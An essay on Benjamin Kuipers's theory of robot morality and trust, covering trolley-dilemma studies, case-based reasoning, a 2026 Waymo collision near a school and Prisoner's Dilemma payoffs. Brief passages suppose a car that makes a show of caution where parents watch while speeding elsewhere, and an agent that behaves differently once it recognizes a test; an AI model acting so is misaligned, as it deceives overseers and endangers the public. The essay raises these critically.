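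In later studies by Malle and Scheutz, a runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot switches it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* added drawings of the decision-maker. People again blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving the train alone, but they judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human.

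Other results are mixed. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites work by Komatsu and colleagues, who found that people judged humans and robots the same way. People also don't always want robots to save the largest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 participants, who thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

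In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) presented 1,002 American adults with another runaway mine train scenario. They asked whether people judge an AI system differently once its human origins are visible, and whether they hold its designers to yet another standard. They describe people's judgments of humans, AI systems and designers as divergent. A designer therefore can't assume that people who would forgive a miner's choice would also forgive the same choice by a robot, or forgive the person who programmed it.

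These findings are a problem for Kuipers if "human-like" morality means reaching the verdicts people accept from each other. A robot that learned from human examples might leave the train on its course, as a repairman could without being blamed, and then be blamed for four deaths. The findings are less of a problem for the structure he proposes. A robot could still have fast rules and slower justifications if its rules differed from ours, and its social layer could learn those rules from people's complaints. Kuipers mentions the 2015 result in his 2018 article but doesn't draw this conclusion.

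Still, blame is weak evidence about what a robot ought to do. If people apply different standards when the robot looks more human, their judgments depend on more than what happens to the miners, whose deaths are just as bad either way.

### Virtue ethics and learning from cases

In the 2016 lecture, Kuipers adds virtue ethics as a third theory, in which the right act is what a person of good character would do. People acquire virtues through practice, much as a craftsman acquires a skill, and the ideal is phronesis, or practical wisdom. When he returns to the surgeon, he argues that the surgeon must not sacrifice the patient because "a good surgeon keeps faith with the patient", and no longer counts missed colonoscopies. This answer also covers the secret version, since a surgeon who kills a patient breaks faith whether or not anybody finds out.

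The theories are less helpful in the switch case, where Kuipers lists a consideration from each without reaching a verdict. His deontological consideration is that allowing preventable deaths is wrong, but somebody's death is preventable whichever way the trolley goes. He suggests that a robot could use each theory to rule out unacceptable options and then rank the rest. If the theories together rule out every option, the robot is stuck, as Scheutz's rule-following robot was.

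Kuipers connects virtue ethics with case-based reasoning, an established AI method that retrieves similar past situations and adapts what someone did in them. In 2018 he wrote a case as ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩, where S is a situation, A the action, S′ the result and v a moral evaluation. His example involves two people in conflict, P and Q.

| Situation (S) | Action (A) | Result (S′) | Evaluation (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
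| P and Q are fighting | P kills Q | Q is dead | Bad |
| P and Q are arguing | They reach an agreement | Both are alive | Good |

If a new conflict resembles both cases, the agent should seek an agreement and avoid killing. It can also try to make the situation more like the argument and less like the fight, perhaps by getting P and Q to sit down.

Cases vary in how much detail they hold. A memory of an actual fight has a lot, the story of Cain and Abel has much less, and "Thou shalt not kill" has so little that Kuipers treats it as a case that works as a rule. A case with less detail matches more situations but gives the agent less help in telling them apart. For example, the commandment fits both a murder and a killing in self-defence.

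The theories now operate at different speeds, in a loop:

1. The robot retrieves similar cases and rules, adapts their actions and acts.
2. When it has time, it examines the consequences, evaluates the result and stores the episode as a new case.
3. Other people question its explanation, which may also change what it has stored.
4. Once many similar cases have the same evaluation, the robot works out which features they share and turns them into a rule.

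Utilitarian reasoning belongs in step 2, where it no longer has to be fast. The 2016 papers leave open how slow reflection gets "compiled" into quick rules, and step 4 begins to explain this. In his lecture slides, Kuipers calls the design a "preliminary sketch" and says that similar cases with different responses need slow analysis.

The trolley problems show how hard that analysis would be. The switch and trapdoor cases both have a trolley, five workers, one victim and somebody at a switch. A robot that compared them by these features would treat them as similar, though most people in the experiments approved of diverting the trolley and rejected opening the trapdoor. The robot has to know which difference between the cases matters, and psychologists still disagree about which one does.

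Step 2 could also teach the robot the opposite of what the good surgeon knows. Suppose the robot learns of a surgeon who secretly killed one patient to save five. If it evaluates the result by counting lives, it will store the case as good and have a precedent for killing in similar situations. To prevent this, the evaluation has to count the betrayal as bad in itself, so it can't be decided by welfare alone. Kuipers lists as an open problem whether a robot can compute such an evaluation.

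### Can anyone follow the robot's reasoning?

Scheutz and Thomas Arnold, who both worked on the 2015 robot study, object to building robot ethics on virtue. Kuipers quotes them as saying that a robot needs a "computationally explicit trackable means of decision making", which they think only deontology and utilitarianism can provide. If a hospital robot withholds a drug, an investigator can check a written rule or a calculation much more easily than a claim that the robot acted as a good nurse would.

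Kuipers argues that advocates of explicit rules underestimate how complicated the world is. He compares the boundary between right and wrong to a fractal, a shape whose edge stays intricate however closely you look, so a simple rule can only approximate that boundary. An explicit rule may also depend on a concept that isn't explicitly defined. "Do not attack non-combatants" is easy to read, but the robot still has to recognize a non-combatant, and Kuipers thinks it would have to learn how from experience.

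Kuipers is right that writing down a rule doesn't make the whole decision trackable. But his own design has the same weakness, because the robot also has to judge which past cases are similar to the current one. It could show an investigator the five cases it relied on, but if a neural network chose them from a hundred thousand, the investigator still wouldn't know why it didn't choose the others. Kuipers admits that the concepts such networks learn are difficult to make explicit enough to explain. Until someone can do that, Scheutz and Arnold have a good case for keeping written limits on the most dangerous actions, even if the robot learns the rest from cases.

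## From signalling good intentions to a theory of trust

People can seldom inspect a robot's reasoning before they have to deal with the robot. A pedestrian about to step in front of a driverless car can only watch whether it is slowing down. The 2016 design therefore includes ways for the robot to signal good intentions as well as make moral judgments.

Kuipers took the idea of signalling from Posner, who wanted to explain why people follow norms that no court enforces. Anyone choosing a partner in business or marriage hopes to find a "good type", someone who values a long relationship above a quick gain. Nobody can observe that trait directly, so people look for signs of it. Kuipers mentions flags and bumper stickers, which may have no moral importance in themselves but show others what kinds of cooperation a person is committed to. A driver can also signal good intentions by coming to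 a complete stop at a junction or waving somebody else through.

In Posner's theory, a signal is informative only if it costs something, because otherwise bad types would send it too. A bumper sticker costs almost nothing, but driving slowly down every narrow street costs a taxi company money each day, and a company that wants a quick profit is less likely to accept that. Slow driving is therefore better evidence of good intentions than a sticker, though the workshop paper doesn't discuss cost.

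### The wrong question

Suppose a child runs in front of a self-driving car too late for it to stop, and swerving would endanger the passengers. Kuipers writes that the common question, whom the car should protect, is "actually the wrong question". By then no answer is right. Cars have to use narrow streets, so no practical way of driving can rule the situation out, but a car can drive slowly where something blocks its view and react visibly to any clue that pedestrians are near. If all self-driving cars did this, he writes, the community would be more likely to conclude that an accident had been unavoidable.

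This advice has two aims, preventing accidents and looking careful, and a car could achieve the second without the first. It might make a show of slowing down beside a playground, where parents are watching, and make up the time by speeding on back streets. A designer who rewarded a robot for people's approval could end up with a car like this.

In 2018, Kuipers named the choice between pedestrian and passengers the "Deadly Dilemma" and argued that either answer would destroy trust. The public wouldn't want cars on the road that kill pedestrians to save their passengers, and nobody would buy a car that might sacrifice its owner. Near misses are far more common than such dilemmas, and a car can learn from them. Looking back, it may find an "upstream" decision point, where a different choice would have avoided the danger. For example, a good driver brakes when a ball bounces out from between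 parked cars, because a child may be chasing it.

By 2022, Kuipers was using this idea to criticize the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people which of two groups an autonomous car should kill and varied the victims' age, number and social class. Its scenarios begin when the car can no longer avoid killing someone. Kuipers would start earlier, where the road narrows and loses its shoulders, when the car can still slow down and nobody has to rank the victims.

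### When caution fails

A careful car may still meet a child it had no reason to expect, and its software will then determine how it responds. In 2022, Kuipers replied that only the lesser of two evils remains at that moment, so the designer's moral choice is to build a car that recognizes the "upstream" decision point, where it can still avoid the dilemma. This approach would prevent most dilemmas, but it leaves open what the car should do in those that still occur.

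Kuipers had already given a better answer in a handbook chapter, *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* (2020). Because a car's perception is imperfect, it can't determine with certainty that it faces a true dilemma, and a near miss is much more likely. It should therefore brake immediately and steer to minimize the risk of injury. This satisfies two norms he proposes, that a robot should never deliberately harm a human and that it should be no more likely than a skilled, alert human to harm one by accident.

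This is sensible, and it spares designers from ranking people by age or class. But it doesn't remove the conflict between pedestrian and passengers. Suppose braking in a straight line leaves a 30% chance of seriously injuring the child. Steering into a parked lorry cuts that to 5% but gives each of two passengers a 10% chance of serious injury. The expected number of injuries falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so the car should steer, but that endangers two passengers who would otherwise have been safe. Whoever writes the steering software still has to decide whether the car may do that, which is the original question with probabilities instead of certain deaths.

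### A collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, published in March (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was travelling empty at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last of five cars queueing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

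In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says that its car braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If so, she was much better off with the automated driver, since an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. But this comparison begins when the child appears, just as the Moral Machine's dilemmas begin when the car can no longer stop.

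Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to leaving out what happened before the crash. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argues that a careful human would have adjusted earlier to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route. He makes the same complaint in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* about companies that call such crashes unavoidable.

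The car was well under the 25 mph limit where it hit the girl, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. A rough calculation suggests that the difference between 15 and 17 mph mattered. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Waymo's figures give a fall of at least

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253.

A car that starts at 15 mph has a squared speed of only 225, so it would have stopped before reaching her. This assumes that both cars start braking at the same place and brake equally hard, and Waymo's speeds are approximate. The girl was also running, so a slower car would have met her at a different point in her path. Still, choosing to drive 2 mph slower a few seconds earlier might have turned the collision into a near miss, which is what Kuipers means by an upstream decision.

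Regulators are asking about that choice too, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the crash. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators ask whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby. They also planned to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to speed limits. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings, so it is too early to call the car careless.

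The crash is also a small test of the 2016 prediction about how a community would react. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* describes a city divided between critics who wanted Waymo's service suspended and some local advocates who defended the company. Kuipers expected agreement only if the cars had visibly been careful, and people disagreed about whether this one had, so the division doesn't refute him. But it does suggest that a car's signals are harder to read than he assumed, since people can see the same car as driving 8 mph under the limit or as speeding up outside a school.

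### Morality in the service of trust

In the workshop paper, trust is one of several ingredients of cooperation, but it became more important to Kuipers within months. In his June 2016 Robohub article on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, he writes that a robot earns trust slowly, through long experience, and can lose it through a single bad decision. Robots that are exact copies might also share whatever trust any one of them earns or loses. Waymo's fleet shows how much that could matter. A human driver who breaks the rules around a school bus doesn't put thousands of other drivers under investigation, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

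The 2018 article treats trust as the aim of morality. Kuipers says that he "inverts this usual dependency", in which morality is the foundation and trust results from it: I trust you because you behave well. A society gains resources when its members cooperate, cooperation requires trust, and morality is one way a society makes its members trustworthy. The article keeps the combination of fast and slow processes from 2016 but no longer cites Haidt, Greene or Posner.

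The 2020 chapter extends the argument to social networks, search engines and corporations. For each, Kuipers asks what people would want to count on. He proposes a norm that nobody will combine the information a person gives to different companies into an invasive profile, and he thinks the big internet companies violate this norm.

In 2022, Kuipers set out the whole theory. He takes his definition of trust from management research: it is a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or behaviour from somebody else. If I spend a day helping to build your barn, I am vulnerable until you help with mine. The theory then links ethics to a society's success in four steps:

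1. Ethical principles teach people how to be trustworthy and how to recognize trustworthiness in others.
2. People who find each other trustworthy can trust each other.
3. Trust lets them cooperate with partners and rely on strangers to follow social norms.
4. Cooperation produces more than people could produce separately, and reliable norms save them the cost of protecting themselves.

Trust also makes planning easier. A driver with a green light doesn't have to plan for every car that might run the red light. These benefits disappear when trust breaks down, and Kuipers worries that a distrustful society could not cooperate well enough to deal with climate change.

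The step from trust to cooperation is partly a matter of definition. Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* that people often cooperate without trust, but they use the word only for a belief that the other person takes your interests to heart. Kuipers replies that under his broader definition the vulnerability in cooperation does require trust, and he classes cooperation under a credible threat as coerced. So when a passenger gets into a robot taxi only because she knows that regulators would ground a dangerous fleet, it is unclear whether she trusts the taxi, the regulators or nobody. Whom she trusts matters more to a designer than the definition does, because it determines whether to spend money on making the car behave courteously or on outside inspections.

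### Rewarding the trustworthy prisoner

The Prisoner's Dilemma looks different in this theory. In 2016 it showed that utility maximizers need moral rules. In 2022, Kuipers blames the description of the game, which counts years in jail and leaves out trustworthiness. He suggests adding 1 to a player's score for cooperating (staying silent) and subtracting 1 for defecting (testifying). The payoffs become:

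| | Partner refuses | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **You testify** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Refusing is now better by one point whatever your partner does, so both prisoners stay silent. Kuipers answers the objection that this is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma by saying that "this is exactly the point".

The result depends on the size of the adjustment. Call the bonus b and the penalty p. Refusing is better if

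- −1 + b > 0 − p, when your partner refuses
- −4 + b > −3 − p, when your partner testifies.

Both conditions reduce to b + p > 1. If the bonus and penalty are equal, each must exceed one half. If each is 0.4, both prisoners still testify.

A year later, Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, used a version of the game with rewards instead of jail terms. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and his partner gets nothing. Against a cooperative partner, adding 1 for cooperating and subtracting 1 for defecting now makes both choices worth 4, so a utility maximizer has no reason to prefer either. The bonus and penalty would have to add up to more than 2 to make cooperating the better choice. Kuipers admits there that the method is "not robust to the choice of reward and penalty values".

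A robot with a fixed bonus and penalty will betray its partner whenever the gain is large enough, which is a serious weakness in a robot design. A designer could raise the bonus and penalty, but would need to know in advance how large the gains from betrayal will be.

The amended game also leaves out trust. Because refusing to testify is always better, your expectations about your partner make no difference. Even if you are certain that he will testify, you stay silent and serve four years. The model makes you trustworthy but gives you no reason to tell good types from bad ones, which was the purpose of signalling. Kuipers compares judging a partner to poker, where a player estimates how willing an opponent is to bluff. But a poker player uses that estimate to predict what the opponent will do, and still wants only to win. The estimate affects the probabilities in the expected-utility formula,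 whereas Kuipers's bonus changes the utilities.

Repeated games handle this better, because players who meet many times can respond to each other's past behaviour. The tit-for-tat strategy, which won two well-known computer tournaments, starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Kuipers finds such solutions fragile, because they can fail when the number of rounds is finite and usually assume that the players repeat the same game. These criticisms are fair, but a robot that meets the same people every day, such as one in a care home, can learn from their past behaviour, which a fixed bonus for cooperating would not reflect.

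### Outsiders and others who can't cooperate

Buchanan, the philosopher Kuipers cites against Curry's theory, accepts that morality began as a way of supporting cooperation, but argues that it is more than that. Critics of the view that morality is only a way of supporting cooperation cite moral rules about sex, dead bodies and the treatment of cattle in India. Kuipers agrees, but thinks trust explains more than it first appears to. For instance, caring for disabled people uses resources on some who may never give anything back. But it also assures everyone else that the community will look after them if they are hurt, so they can take risks on its behalf, such as joining a dangerous hunt.

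That explanation works for members of the community. It gives a weaker reason to help a foreigner nobody will meet again, and hardly any reason to spare a stray dog. A robot that valued others only for their part in a network of trust would miss what is wrong with cruelty to either.

People can also cooperate against outsiders. In his 2023 article, Kuipers concedes that a strong, trusting society may still treat others badly. His favourite example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, illustrates this better than he acknowledges, because the two prisoners are partners in crime who both get shorter sentences when they trust each other. If the game included the people they robbed, their silence might no longer look like the best outcome. Robots could create the same problem on the road if a company's cars always let each other merge and made everyone else wait. To prevent this, a designer has to decide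 whose welfare counts before asking who can trust whom.

### From climbing ropes to agents

The 2023 article also compares trusting an AI to trusting a climbing rope. A climber cares only whether the rope will hold, not whether it means well. Kuipers thought trust in AI systems was also only about reliability "for the time being", because each system was reliable or unreliable by a single fixed standard. He expected that as the systems became more sophisticated, people would judge them more as they judge each other, by their ability, benevolence and integrity.

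The comparison with a rope no longer fits the most capable systems. AI agents in 2026 take instructions in ordinary language and choose their own steps towards a goal. Some refuse harmful instructions, as most of the models given robot arms did. An agent that recognizes a test might also behave differently outside it, whereas a rope behaves the same way in a test as on a cliff. A good record is therefore weaker evidence for such an agent than for a rope, and people have reason to ask what the agent is trying to do.

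Judging agents as if they were people has its own risks. In humans, abilities tend to go together, so someone who explains a medical problem well probably understands it. Kuipers warned in 2020 that people make the same assumption about machines and trust them too much. His 2018 article cites an experiment in which people in an emergency followed a robot despite evidence that it was malfunctioning. So it still makes sense to check an agent's abilities one at a time, even if that is no longer enough.

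Kuipers, now an emeritus professor, has kept to the theory. In *A Focus on Trust*, a recent profile for Swarthmore College's magazine, Mackenzie quotes him on the Prisoner's Dilemma: "It is the model that is wrong, not the math." He still wants to combine rules, virtues and utility, and calls a focus on trust and cooperation "the key to figuring this out".

His teaching has the same emphasis. *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543* (Kuipers, 2026) lists the readings for his course on ethics for AI and robotics, in a draft dated 17 days before the Santa Monica crash. Students read his 2022 essay for the fourth lecture and his 2020 chapter alongside the Moral Machine study for the seventh. Koopman gives the eighth, on regulating autonomous vehicles, and later lectures cover existential threats and whether AI can be aligned with human values. Neither of the 2016 papers is assigned for any of the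 27 lectures.
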